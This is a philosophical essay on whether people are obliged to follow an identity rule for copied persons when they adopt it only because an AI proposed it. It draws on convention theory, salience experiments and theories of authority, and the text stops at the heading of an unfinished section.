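# Is an identity convention legitimate if people adopt it only because an AI proposed it?

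## Copied people, rival identity rules and an AI's proposal

An identity rule is a social rule that settles which later being counts as the same person as an earlier one. Ordinary life rarely calls for one, because each person has one body and one run of memories. The woman who signed a contract in March is plainly the woman who owes the money in June. No machine can copy people today, but the thought experiment is useful for the theory of social rules. A society with such machines would have to choose an identity rule, and several might work equally well. A very easy way to choose would be for a powerful AI system to name one, which everybody would then follow because they expected everyone else to. It is much less clear whether anyone would be obliged to follow it.

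### Ana's loan, marriage and house

Suppose a machine scans Ana and builds a second body with the same memories, habits and character. Two women wake up, one in the original body and one in the new one. Each is a branch, meaning any being that continues a person after copying, including the one in the original body. Both remember signing for a loan and getting married, and both expect to sleep in the same house tonight. Who owes the loan, who is married to Ana's spouse, and who owns the house?

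Under the original rule, the woman in the original body keeps Ana's whole standing, meaning her debts, her marriage and her property. The other branch starts with no debts and no property. Under the shared rule, all branches hold that standing together, so the bank may collect from either woman, both are married to the spouse and both own the house. The successor rule gives everything to the branch that Ana named before the copying, even if that leaves the woman in the original body with nothing.

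A society could probably run on any one of these rules, but not on a mixture. If the bank follows the original rule while the land registry follows the successor rule, one branch may have to repay the loan on a house that belongs to the other. The bank, the registry, the spouse, the employer and the tax office therefore all have a reason to use the same rule, and a much weaker reason to care which. This section assumes for now that the three rules are equally workable, meaning that no one affected has a good reason to prefer one to another, provided that everyone follows the same one. The woman who walks out with nothing may dispute that assumption. Some philosophers hold that personal identity itself depends partly on convention, but the case requires only that the bank has to bill someone.

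### Coordination problems and conventions

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention*, a book of 1969, gave the standard account of situations like this. A coordination problem is a situation in which each person mainly wants to do what the others do, and more than one shared choice would serve. Drivers on a winding road care little whether they keep left or right, so long as the oncoming drivers do likewise. When a telephone call drops, both parties want one of them to ring back while the other waits, and it hardly matters who does which. (That counts as doing the same thing if one describes it as "following the same rule about who rings".)

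Lewis's exact definition starts from an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could have done better by changing his own choice alone. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any single person, himself or somebody else, had chosen differently. For example, I want to keep left if you do, and I also want you to keep left if I do. The equilibrium is proper if each person strictly prefers it to any other outcome he could have reached, given what the others chose. A coordination problem has at least two proper coordination equilibria, and the interests of the people in it mostly coincide, though they may have different favourites. In one of Lewis's examples, two people want to meet and each prefers a different place, but they care far more about meeting than about where. Ana's bank might like the shared rule best, since it gives the bank two debtors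 to pursue, and still prefer any common rule to having none.

A convention is a regularity in behavior that each person follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well or nearly as well. In Lewis's first definition, which he later refined, everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. In Oberlin, Ohio, where Lewis grew up, the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and it became the practice for the original caller to call back. The older person could have called back instead, or the one whose name came first alphabetically, with only a little more trouble.

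This definition doesn't depend on where the regularity came from. Lewis imagines four campers who agree once on which way each will go for firewood. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never heard of it has replaced one of them, but each still goes in his own direction so that he has the ground to himself. A convention also doesn't have to be a good one. Hunters who catch rabbits separately follow a convention even when they could all eat better by hunting a stag together, because no one can bring down the stag alone. An identity rule that an AI announced would therefore count as a convention once people followed it for the right sort of reason, but that wouldn't show whether it was a good rule.

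### Standing out

People can follow precedent once a convention is established, but there is none the first time. Lewis thought explicit agreement was an especially good way to start a convention, but a large society cannot easily reach one, and people often coordinate without it. They choose an option that is salient, meaning that it stands out to everyone, so each person expects the others to choose it. The salient option does not have to be the best, and Lewis remarks that it could even be uniquely bad.

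He took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Schelling put small puzzles to informal samples of people. In one, two players who cannot communicate each choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, the first player gets $3 and the second gets $2. If both choose tails, the prizes swap, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Heads was the choice of 16 of 22 first players and 15 of 22 second players. Most second players thus went for the smaller prize, because it was the one they could hope to get.

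None of the three identity rules is such an obvious favourite. The original rule stands out because it stays closest to the way things already are, the shared rule because it treats the branches alike, and the successor rule because it follows Ana's own instructions. Lewis saw that when options are conspicuous in different respects, people coordinate only if they all weigh those respects in similar ways.

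An outsider can break the deadlock. Schelling describes a bystander who steps into an intersection during a traffic jam and starts directing cars. He is not a policeman, his directions have "only the power of suggestion", and he makes some cars wait while he waves others through. Drivers obey him anyway, because they need some common source of suggestion and even those he treats worst do better than they would in the jam. A couple who lose each other in a department store are in the same position when they see a sign from the management suggesting the information booth as a meeting place. Schelling says that people who need such a signal cannot be choosy about where it comes from.

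### From announcement to convention

An AI that proposes an identity rule, such as the successor rule, does what the bystander does at the crossroads, but on a large scale.

1. The AI announces on every channel at the same hour that everyone should use the successor rule. It gives no reasons and attaches no penalties.
2. Everyone hears, and can see that everyone else has heard. The announcement becomes common knowledge: everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.
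3. A manager at Ana's bank wonders which rule the land registry will use. The successor rule is the only one that anybody has just singled out, so she thinks the registry somewhat more likely to use it than either of the others.
4. She supposes that the registrar is thinking the same about her, and her expectation firms up.
5. Given that expectation, the successor rule is her best choice. The registrar, the spouse and the employer get there by the same route, and by acting on the expectation they make it true.

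The publicity in the second step matters because if the AI had written to each person privately, the manager would know the rule but not whether the registrar did. The endless "and so on" is less important. Lewis doubted that people often hold expectations beyond about the fourth level ("I expect that you expect that I expect ..."). In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (2000) thinks it should be enough that people hold the first few levels and have some reason to believe in the rest.

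*Salience reasoning in coordination games* (Schönherr, 2021) raises a stranger objection to the fourth step. In its example, you and I are friends who have always met for lunch at McDonald's, and I predict from this habit that you will go there again. But if I also know that you are predicting my choice, I should predict yours only from where I think you expect me to go, and the habit no longer counts as evidence. Thinking about what others think thus undermines the reasoning from salience that it was meant to support. Schönherr's remedy is that people may rely on the salient fact as long as they suspend judgement about what others believe that others will do. The objection does little damage to the AI's proposal, because the manager can stop at the third step, where a modest expectation about the registry already gives her a reason to act.

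Suppose two people get 10 each if they use the same rule and 0 if they use different rules. If both choose at random among three rules, the probability that they both pick any particular rule is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the probability that they match is 3/9 = 1/3. Each can expect 10/3, or about 3.3, a third of what they would get by matching.

Now the AI names a rule. Say I think the other person follows it with probability *p*, and otherwise picks evenly between the other two. Following the named rule is worth 10*p* to me. Either of the others is worth 10 × (1 − *p*)/2, which is 5(1 − *p*). Following is best when

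10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1/3.

One third is the probability that chance alone would give, so even a slight tilt towards the named rule makes following it the better choice. Following yields 4 against 3 at *p* = 0.4, and 9 against 0.5 at *p* = 0.9. In a large population where people deal with each other at random, *p* is the share of others who follow the rule. As that share rises above a third, the advantage of following grows, which draws in more people.

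The threshold depends on the set-up, as Lewis stressed for coordination problems in general. If I think that everyone who ignores the AI will fall back on the original rule, instead of splitting evenly, that rule is worth 10(1 − *p*) to me and I need *p* above 1/2. A mild preference for the original rule has a smaller effect. With an even split, someone for whom a match on that rule is worth 12 follows the AI once *p* passes 0.375. The threshold rises much further if a person who follows the named rule and finds herself alone loses 30, perhaps because she has sold a house that nobody else thinks was hers. With an even split, she needs *p* to exceed 7/9, or about 0.78. Salience works most easily where a failed attempt does little harm, which is not the case for some of the things Ana owns and owes.

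### Gilbert's objection

All of this assumes that *p* rises when the AI makes its proposal. Margaret Gilbert (1989), in *Rationality and Salience*, denied that reason alone could justify such a rise. In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has four buttons, coloured red, blue, yellow and purple. If they press the same colour they go free, and otherwise they die. Before they choose, a radio announcer describes the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets, the soup and the dessert are all red. Red now stands out to both prisoners, and both know this.

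Sally should press red if Joe will. But when she considers what Joe will do, she finds that he faces the same question about her and has nothing else to go on. Repeating this reasoning never gives her a premise that makes red more likely. Probabilities don't help, since she still needs some reason to give red more than a one-in-four chance. The philosopher Jane Heal objected that choosing the salient colour is the only way to coordinate. Gilbert answers that they would coordinate just as well if both pressed blue. She adds a case in which the announcer says that both prisoners have a horror of red and would do anything to avoid it. Red would then stand out more than ever, but pressing it would be foolish.

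The argument looks right within its limits. In the identity case, perfectly rational strangers who knew nothing about each other's habits would have no reason to move *p* from one third, where all three rules do equally well.

But people do know something about each other's habits. Gilbert sets that knowledge aside to see what reason can do by itself, and she accepts that including it changes the result. If people feel drawn to the option that stands out, and know this about one another, each has a good reason to choose it. Lewis had noticed that even less is needed. Each person only has to think the others would pick that option as a last resort, whether or not they would. Gilbert found this picture disturbing, since everyone in it is wrong about everyone else. She thought it more likely that people start by feeling drawn to the option and see no reason to resist, though one participant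 in an informal experiment of hers explained his choice by everybody else's "suggestibility".

The economist Robert Sugden concludes in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that a theory of convention rests on an empirical premise about people. He reads Schelling as never embarrassed by this. Advice to players is good if it serves each of them given what the others will actually do, and still serves each of them when the others follow it too. "Follow the option that stands out" meets both conditions among people who tend to follow that option.

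Experiments support such a tendency. McAdams reports a study by Van Huyck and colleagues of two-person games with three equally good ways to match, which is the structure of Ana's case. When the experimenters sent a message suggesting one of the three, coordination rose from 40% to 98%. Participants may have trusted the experimenters to know something about the game, so a second study he reports is better evidence. Wilson and Rhodes chose one of four players at random and let that player send the others a suggestion. Coordination rose from 17.8% to 78.9%, although the sender had no special knowledge or official role.

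How people reason when they coordinate is less settled. Postema's *Salience Reasoning* (2008) argues that they reason in common more than they predict one another, asking "what should we do?" and finding the answer that makes sense for the group. The experiments it cites are mixed. Students in Amsterdam fit that account better, while students in Nottingham fit the rival one. An AI's announcement could work on either account, but it would work because of how people happen to regard the AI. An AI that most people loathed could make a rule fail by naming it. If I think only one person in ten will follow the AI, the named rule is worth 1 to me and each of the others is worth 4.5.

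### What salience alone leaves out

Influence works through salience alone when it only makes an option stand out, without threats, rewards or arguments that the option is better. It would be hard for a real AI system with great power to limit its influence to salience, and the differences between these kinds of influence matter.

Threats and rewards change the payoffs. Suppose the AI imposes a fine of 12 on anyone who uses a rule other than the one it named. That person gets −2 at best, while a follower gets 0 at worst, so following is better whatever the others do, and there is no longer a coordination problem. Lewis makes the same point about a public promise so strong that the speaker will keep it whatever happens, which removes the problem rather than solving it. Not every penalty is that decisive. Lewis thought American drivers would move to the left if everyone else did, whether or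 not there was a highway patrol.

Expertise and argument work by changing people's opinion of the rules. The manager might adopt the successor rule because the AI has persuaded her that it is fairer, or because she assumes that such a capable system must have good reasons. Salience does not depend on these opinions. If everyone learned that the AI had picked its rule by rolling a die, they would stop deferring to its judgement, but the successor rule would still be salient because it was the one everybody had heard named. Schelling's own evidence does not fully separate these effects. He asked people to imagine a quarrel over the reward for $16 that one person had lost and another had found. A mediator proposes $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 respondents claimed what he had suggested. But Schelling described the mediator as well known and respected, and had him call the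 split "reasonable", so some respondents may have deferred to him or agreed with him.

McAdams shows that a source needs little to coordinate people in the pure case. If a government announced that drivers should keep left, they might well do so even if everyone knew that such announcements carried no penalty. Two separated friends could find each other at one of three possible meeting places because a newspaper happened to print a front-page story about it. But the source must be distinctive. If many religious leaders endorse rival systems of measurement and a single government endorses one, people may converge on the government's choice even if they respect the government no more than the clergy. Three AI systems that proposed three different identity rules would do little to help people converge on one.

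McAdams notes that officials whose announcements shift behaviour will appear to have predicted the shift, and that this reputation makes people attend more closely to the next announcement. If an AI settled the identity rule by salience alone, people would probably adopt its next proposal more readily.

Suppose the pure case occurs, in which the AI only named the successor rule and everyone uses it. Ana had named the new body as her successor, and the woman in the old body comes to the registry to ask about her house. The registrar turns her away, truthfully explaining that the bank, the courts and every other registry use the successor rule, and that using another would only cause confusion. This is a good reason for him to follow the rule, but it is not obviously a reason for her to accept the loss of her home. Nor does it become one when he adds that the rule began as a suggestion from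 an AI that claimed no authority, meaning no power to give people duties by directing them.

She is asking about legitimacy, the moral standing of a rule, or of the way it was chosen, that makes it proper to expect people to comply. McAdams says explicitly that a message can lead people to settle on one option even if they think its source has no legitimacy. So the fact that everybody follows the AI's rule is no evidence that the rule is legitimate. If the woman in the old body ought to comply, it must be for some other reason, perhaps the good that a settled rule does or some feature of the selection process that picked this rule from the workable ones. A convention that people adopted only because an AI proposed it may have both of these, or neither.

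## Whether a rule people follow because it stands out also obliges them

If the registrar tells the woman in the old body that the successor rule is binding, he might mean any of three things. He might mean the rule is stable, because each person keeps following it as long as they expect the others to. He might mean it is prudent for her to follow it, since she will only make trouble for herself if she acts as though the house were still hers. Or he might mean she has a duty to follow it, so that refusing would be wrong and would give somebody a fair complaint against her.

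Whether a rule is stable, whether it is prudent to follow, and whether people have a duty to follow it are separate questions. Suppose she still knows the alarm code, and the other branch is away for the weekend. If she could sleep in her old bedroom without anyone ever finding out, the rule would survive and she would have no prudential reason to stay out, but she might still have a duty to. Or suppose no shopkeeper in a town serves members of a certain religion, because any who did would lose his other customers. That practice is stable, and a new shopkeeper would be prudent to go along with it, but he has no duty to, and he probably has a duty not to.

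Lewis's account of convention explains stability and prudence. In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Verbeek (2008) explains that norms seem to face a dilemma. Either a person already has good reasons to do what the norm requires, and the norm adds nothing, or she has none, and it is hard to see why a rational person would comply. Conventions escape this dilemma because they can give people a reason they did not have before. The manager at Ana's bank, for example, had no reason to favour the successor rule until it became the convention. But Verbeek also separates why an individual should comply with a norm from whether the norm itself can be justified, and answering one question may leave the other open.

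Someone with legitimate authority can give people a duty to obey, which is more than making obedience stable or prudent. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to obey it and a duty not to interfere when the police enforce it. A ruler who keeps order and gets most people to obey has de facto authority, but possibly nothing more. Thomas Hobbes thought anyone able to do this deserved obedience, but according to the encyclopedia most later writers have disagreed. An AI that only names a rule is in a weaker position than Hobbes's ruler because it doesn't back its proposal with sanctions.

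### People also follow a spinner

Even if nearly everybody does what the AI proposes, they may not see anything in it that deserves obedience. An experiment by McAdams and the legal scholar Janice Nadler, reported in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003), gives good reason to think so. It tested whether a message could guide people's choices when following it meant that one of them would lose.

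They used the Hawk/Dove game, in which two players each decide whether to insist (Hawk) or give way (Dove). If both give way, each earns $1. If one insists and the other gives way, the one who insists earns $2 and the other gets nothing. If both insist, each loses $1. This game resembles a quarrel over Ana's house more closely than the previous section's matching games do, since each branch would like to live there but a long court fight could leave both worse off than giving way would.

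The participants were 103 undergraduates. Eight served as leaders and did not play. The others played about nine rounds, each against a new, anonymous partner, and never saw the words "Hawk" and "Dove". Some groups received no message. In others, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round, and it pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other gives way. In the remaining groups, a leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by drawing tickets and others by their scores on a quiz about a recent election. Everyone who received a message was told they were free to ignore it.

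| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| No message (compared with what the message would have been) | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader drawn by ticket | 74% |
| Leader with a top quiz score | 76% |

Most of the rise came from the spinner. Leaders who won the quiz did better than the spinner by a margin unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.043). The evidence that leaders drawn by ticket did better than the spinner is weaker (*p* = 0.129), and the experiment detected no difference between the two kinds of leader.

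It isn't hard to see why a player might obey a spinner that points against her. Say that it has told her to give way, and that she thinks her partner will follow it and insist with probability *r*. If she gives way she can expect 1 − *r*. If she insists she can expect 2(1 − *r*) − *r*, which is 2 − 3*r*. Giving way is better when

1 − *r* > 2 − 3*r*, that is, when *r* > 1/2.

At *r* = 0.65 she can expect 0.35 from giving way and only 0.05 from insisting. So prudence is enough to explain why she complies, and nobody would say she owed the spinner obedience. If compliance rises by 14 percentage points when the source is a device that picks at random, high compliance with an AI's proposal is not evidence that the AI has authority.

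The players' opinions afterwards are harder to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fairness of their opponents' choices at an average of 5.30 when the opponent had followed the message and 4.54 when he had not. They minded most when someone insisted after the message had told him to give way. McAdams and Nadler suggest that in situations like this, people expect others to do whatever stands out, and those others come to feel obligated to do it. On that view, the feeling of obligation can develop within an hour.

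McAdams and Nadler think a more flattering explanation is also possible. Two players who randomize as game theory recommends can each expect 0.5 per round, while two who always follow the spinner can each expect 1. A player who ignores the spinner after it goes against him therefore spoils an arrangement that was good for both players beforehand. This could give him a real duty to follow it, not just a feeling of one. But that duty depends on the spinner having even odds, and on several rounds being played, so that a player who loses now may win later. The woman in the old body had neither, because the AI named a single rule once, and under that rule she lost her house.

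The experiment bears directly on the AI's proposal because it tests salience, and it suggests that even people who stand to lose from the proposal could follow it. But the stakes were very small, and some players may have followed the spinner only to please the experimenters, who had introduced it and invited them to consider it.

### Rules set by ChatGPT

A more recent experiment tested whether people would follow a rule because an AI had set it. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, recruited 977 Americans online and showed each of them 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant, who kept the coins that were left, pressed a button. The rule was to press the button only after a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, so anyone who waited gave up $1.20 of a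 possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one.

Half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half that another user of the recruitment site had. This was true in a sense, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT and a group of users whether they would impose such a rule. ChatGPT said yes in 45 of 100 separate conversations, and 28% of the users did. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the human's rule more readily, but 64.3% followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9% followed the human's. The two groups also had similar beliefs about how many others would comply and whether compliance was appropriate. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to other users (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this didn't produce a difference in compliance.

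Participants were not coordinating, because they gained nothing by doing what the others did, so the result cannot show that an AI makes an option salient. It offers some evidence of deference to whoever sets a rule, but participants may also have been deferring to the researchers, who presented the rule in both groups and ran the session. Participants also read "There is a rule for this", which is stronger than the usual wording of a proposal.

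Still, if about two in three people will pay to follow a pointless rule attributed to ChatGPT, many people may treat a powerful AI's proposal as an instruction, however it is worded. Some would follow it even if they didn't expect others to. When the researchers asked those in the ChatGPT group what they would do at each possible level of compliance by others, 31% said they would follow the rule in every case. In that group, 44% said they would comply if hardly anyone else did, and 66% if nearly everyone did. An identity rule could therefore spread partly through salience and partly through plain obedience, and it would be hard to tell from outside which was leading people to follow it.

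The participants also said what people should do in such situations, and their median answer was to always follow the rule. It is hard to believe that they had a duty to let $1.20 disappear for nobody's benefit. So a widespread opinion that people ought to comply is not much better evidence of a duty than compliance itself.

### From the need for a rule to the authority of whoever supplies it

A better case for a duty starts from what a common rule does for people. The legal philosopher John Finnis (1985) argues in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* that political authority is best explained as a source of solutions to coordination problems. Here is a simplified version of the argument, applied to identity rules.

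1. People need a common identity rule, because none of the workable rules does much good unless nearly everyone follows it.
2. A group can settle on one rule and keep to it only through unanimity or through authority.
3. Unanimity is not available.
4. So whoever can effectively select a rule has authority to do so, and people have a duty to follow the rule selected.

Finnis uses a polluted river to show why people need a common scheme. A quarter of the population might want the water really pure, another quarter a free sewer, another quarter unlimited dumping for a fee, and the rest limited dumping under supervision. If each group follows its own scheme, no scheme has more than 25% compliance and none brings any significant benefit. A mixture of identity rules would fail in the same way.

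The claim about unanimity is also plausible. Finnis points out that everyone has to keep agreeing for as long as people are carrying out the scheme, not just at the start. Ana might have been happy with the successor rule on the day she named the new body, but one of the women who woke up the next morning had reason to change her mind.

That leaves the claim that the only choices are unanimity and authority. The legal philosopher Leslie Green replies to arguments of this kind that expectations can sustain a convention without any authority. The manager and the registrar can both keep using the successor rule even though neither thinks it is the best rule or that the AI had any right to pick it.

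Finnis argues that in the coordination problems of game theory, a person who departs from the established solution is more irrational than wrong, since he defeats his own purpose. These problems are therefore a poor model for law, because people often have sensible reasons to break the law. He complains that Green (1983), in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good*, overlooked the difference between this narrow sense of a coordination problem and a broader one. In the broader sense, a coordination problem exists wherever many people would gain a lot by acting together and have enough shared interest to make this attractive, even if some of them would rather have no scheme than the one on offer. In such cases, expectations about what others will do may not be enough to make everyone comply.

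Green and Finnis each seem right about different people. Green's reply fits the manager and the registrar, who only want to match, so saying that the AI has authority would add nothing for them. Finnis is interested in people like the woman in the old body, who would gain by breaking the rule if she could get away with it. Everyone expects her to move out, but that doesn't remove the temptation to stay. If the rule is to oblige her, rather than just be prudent to follow, the obligation has to come from something besides that expectation.

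But an effective selector doesn't necessarily have authority over her. The spinner was fairly effective too, and it had no authority over anyone. People's need for someone to select a rule shows at most that it would be good if someone had the authority to do so. Unless one agrees with Hobbes, it doesn't give that authority to whoever selects a rule first.

Finnis relies on fairness as well as effectiveness. His example is a farmer beside a river who thinks the policy against pollution is a mistake and knows it will cost him money. Finnis says that neither a propaganda campaign, even one run by the government, nor a growing practice among his neighbours gives this man sufficient reason to stop polluting. A law does, because he benefits from the rest of the legal system. It protects his buildings, makes his customers pay him and supports the price of his produce, all by imposing burdens on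 other people. Since he takes those benefits, in fairness he should bear his share of the burdens, including those he would have voted against. Finnis calls the relevant quality of a legal system its "general salience". The law is presented as the solution to every coordination problem, and it merits that position by being quick, clear, stable and general in its terms, and by restraining the officials who enforce it.

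On this account, the AI's proposal obliges the woman in the old body no more than the campaign obliges the farmer. The proposal concerns a single question, and she has received no benefits from the AI in other matters that would oblige her to accept a loss in this one. An AI that proposed many rules and was generally followed would come closer to creating an obligation, since people would gain from some of its proposals and lose from others. But it would still need the law's safeguards against arbitrary decisions, which are harder for a machine to copy than the law's speed and clarity. If a legislature enacted the successor rule, she would be in the same position as the farmer. She would then owe compliance to her fellow citizens, who accept burdens for her sake, and not to the AI that first proposed the rule.

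### Duties that come from the practice

Finnis was arguing against the philosopher Joseph Raz, who denied that there is any general duty to obey the law, even in a good society with a just legal system. Raz accepted that people have moral reasons to join in useful schemes, such as keeping a river clean, and that law helps to set up such schemes by making public what each person has to do. But he thought these moral reasons come entirely from the scheme's existence. In a passage Finnis quotes, Raz says it "matters not at all to one's moral reasoning" whether the law maintains the practice, enthusiasts keep it going by urging others to take part, or it grew up by itself.

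If Raz is right, it matters much less whether people adopted a rule only because an AI proposed it. The AI's proposal would be one more way for a practice to begin. The registrar should use the successor rule because thousands of people now plan their lives around the register, and using a different rule would leave some of them married to a stranger or unable to sell a house. He owes this to them, and would owe it equally if the rule had developed over a century.

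Ferreira (2017), in *Limited Conventions about Morals*, gives a more exact account of how a mere convention could produce a duty. People often share moral principles that leave open what each of them should do when the right action depends on how others act, and a convention can settle this. In Ferreira's example, someone who wants to be served without treating other customers badly should queue in most shops, but in a crowded bar, where people make their way to the counter, he may not get served if he queues. On this view, commands bind when they express a convention of that sort. Almost everyone accepts that people should pay their debts, but this principle was made for people who have one body each and does not determine which branch of Ana should pay. Once an identity rule is established, the principle does determine this. The duty to pay rests on the old principle, and the debtor owes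 it to the bank.

This works well for the loan, where the principle is clear and the only question is who the debtor is. It works much less well for the house. People also share a principle against taking someone's home when she has done nothing wrong, and the woman in the old body will say that this principle already answers the question. Whether she is right depends on whether the three rules really are equally workable. Turturea (2011) defends a similar attempt to base political obligation on people's mutual expectations, but insists that those expectations remain open to moral criticism. A convention may bind people when it settles an open question, but the case for it is weaker when it overrides someone's good claim.

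Raz and Finnis disagree mainly about people who do not share the scheme's aim. It makes little difference to someone who wants the river clean whether the practice came from a statute or a campaign. For a farmer who thinks the scheme is misguided, Finnis has the stronger argument, because the mere existence of the practice gives the farmer nothing he should value. The woman in the old body is between these two cases. She needs some identity rule as much as anyone, if only to know whether she can open a bank account, but she has no reason to be grateful for this one.

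### Authority as a service

Raz thought that authority was possible but had to be justified case by case. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) sets out his service conception, which Turturea discusses as a leading answer to people who hold that no one can accept authority without giving up his own judgement. On this conception, one person normally has authority over another if the second would do better at acting on the reasons he already has by following the first person's directives than by deciding for himself. A directive should be based on those same reasons. When it is authoritative, it also replaces them, so the person follows it instead of weighing them himself.

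The AI does surprisingly well on this test in the registrar's case. He mainly has reason to use the same rule as everyone else, and while he waits to see which rule that will be, he is more likely to succeed by following the AI than by guessing. The usual worry about surrendering one's judgement is that an authority will sometimes direct people against the balance of reasons as they see it. That worry is also milder here, because if the three rules are equally workable, he has no reason to prefer a rule other than the AI's.

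One obstacle is that in the pure case the AI gives no directive. It only proposes a rule, and people decide for themselves what to do with it. People readily followed ChatGPT's rule about the coins, but even if they treat a suggestion as an order, that does not give the AI an authority it never claimed.

The other obstacle is a condition that Raz stated most clearly in a later essay, *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Someone can have authority only over matters in which it is more important to get the decision right than to make it oneself. Choosing a friend or a husband is a typical exception. An expert might well choose better, but most people would still prefer to choose for themselves, and would be right to. An identity rule covers matters of both kinds. Ana seems to have little reason to care about personally deciding which branch has to repay the bank, but her spouse may care a great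 deal about choosing which of two women to go on living with. The AI could perhaps supply a rule for which name the tax office needs on a form, but it would have no authority over which woman the spouse lives with.

Raz allowed that authority can cover some people and subjects but not others, so the AI could, without contradiction, have authority over the registrar about the register and none over the spouse about the marriage. It is hard to see that it would have any over the woman in the old body. Following the rule may help her avoid a hopeless quarrel, which she has reason to do, but it does not help her act on her reasons to keep her house.

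Even where the service is real, she and the registrar may not owe the AI anything because of it. If a good cookery book makes me a better cook, I am foolish to ignore it, but I do not wrong the book or its author. The service conception shows that the registrar has reason to let the proposal settle the matter. If he also has a duty to do so, it comes from the reasons that the proposal serves, and those concern the people who depend on the register.

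### Reasons that were already there

In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), the philosopher David Enoch asks whether a grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less of it. In a sense she does, but only by changing the facts so as to trigger a reason they already had, which is to save money. A request or a command is different. When you ask me to move my bag off a seat, you intend your request to be my reason, and you intend me to recognise that intention. Enoch treats authority as a special case of this more ambitious kind of reason-giving, in which the reason is a duty.

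An AI that works by salience alone is like the grocer. The registrar already had a reason to use whatever rule the others use. The announcement leads him to expect that they will use the successor rule, and that triggers his reason in favour of it. If he learned that nobody else was going to follow the rule, he would have no reason left to follow it, and it would be odd to say that of a command from someone with real authority. If he learned instead that the AI had published the announcement by mistake, he would have the same reason as before, as long as everyone was following the rule.

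The AI triggers a conditional reason of the form "if the others use this rule, I should use it too", and it can trigger a duty only if that conditional was already a duty. For the registrar it probably was. He took a job keeping a register that other people can rely on, so he already owed it to them to use whichever rule became common. For the woman in the old body, the conditional would have to be "if the others all treat my house as someone else's, I must give it up", and it is far from obvious that she ever had such a duty. She may have had a weaker one, such as a duty not to break in or harass the clerks, since she can reasonably owe other people that much while she disputes the rule.

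### Institutions that stand out

Salience might have a larger moral role than this if people have a duty to support whatever stands out as able to do justice. Jeremy Waldron argued for something like this in *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993). He holds that people have a natural duty to support just institutions, which binds them whether or not they have agreed to it. One objection is that several just institutions might compete for support in the same place. If two sets of courts divide up the land in one valley by different rules, there will be conflict even if both sets of rules are fair. The people in the valley therefore have to back one of them, and Waldron's answer is that they should back the one that stands out. On his view, an institution has a claim on their allegiance if it is just, effective and the salient one for the territory.

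Salience matters morally here because it picks out one of several candidates that are already good enough. This seems to be the right model for the favourable version of the AI case. If all three identity rules were just, and courts and registries could apply any of them, then once an announcement made the successor rule stand out, people's duty of justice would require them to support the institutions that apply it, since those institutions could now settle disputes between them. People would owe this support to each other and not to the AI, just as those who respect a boundary don't owe that to the surveyor who happened to draw it.

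By Waldron's conditions, the proposal is also incomplete, because naming a rule does not create an institution that could hear the woman in the old body, correct a mistake about which body Ana named, or decide what happens when she named nobody. If the successor rule is unjust to that woman, its effectiveness and salience do not make it binding, because on Waldron's view salience only selects among institutions that pass the test of justice. Critics who think that a political duty needs the agreement of those who have it would reject his starting point. Green's *The Authority of the State* concludes that only the consent of the governed could justify the authority states claim, and denies that there is a general obligation to obey the law.

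### Norms that people are committed to

Laura Valentini's *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023) traces the duty to follow a norm to the people who uphold it. Many social norms have no deep justification. It would do no harm if guests in some country kept their shoes on indoors, but if my hosts there care about the custom of taking them off, I have some duty to follow it. Valentini's explanation is that people commit themselves to norms, and if I flout a norm for no good reason, I fail to respect them as agents who have made that commitment. On her account, the duty holds only if the commitment is really theirs, it is morally acceptable, and respecting it does not burden the other person too much.

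Valentini's account is the clearest about whom a duty is owed to, namely the people who are committed to the norm. An AI that only named the successor rule isn't one of them, and on the first morning nobody else is either. The manager and the registrar would both switch to the original rule tomorrow if each expected the other to. They have a convention, but no one is committed to it, so on Valentini's view the woman in the old body has nothing in it to respect yet.

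This could change, perhaps quickly. By the end of a single session, McAdams and Nadler's players were calling it unfair to ignore a spinner. Over several years, people would rely on the rule when carefully naming successors and marrying branches, and they would come to resent anybody who tried to claim a house that had gone to another. By then they might well be committed to the rule, and a later branch who broke it just to avoid filling in a form would wrong them. So the convention could be stable and prudent to follow for some time before anyone had a duty of this kind to follow it.

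The passage of time would do less to oblige the woman who lost her home. Her neighbours' commitment gives her some reason to go along with them, as a guest has some reason to take off his shoes. But she would have to give up almost everything she owned, while the guest only has to put up with a little discomfort.

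## Whether the rival identity rules are equally workable

The registrar can best reply to the woman in the old body that somebody had to get the house and nothing important depended on who it was. If the three identity rules really are equally workable, she was just unlucky. Otherwise, she can object to the rule itself as well as to how people came to adopt it.

His reply depends on two claims. The first is that no identity rule is the true one, so an AI that names a rule cannot get the answer wrong. The second is that no one does worse under one rule than under another. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. There is no true rate of income tax, for example, but some people would lose from a high one.

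### Parfit's empty questions

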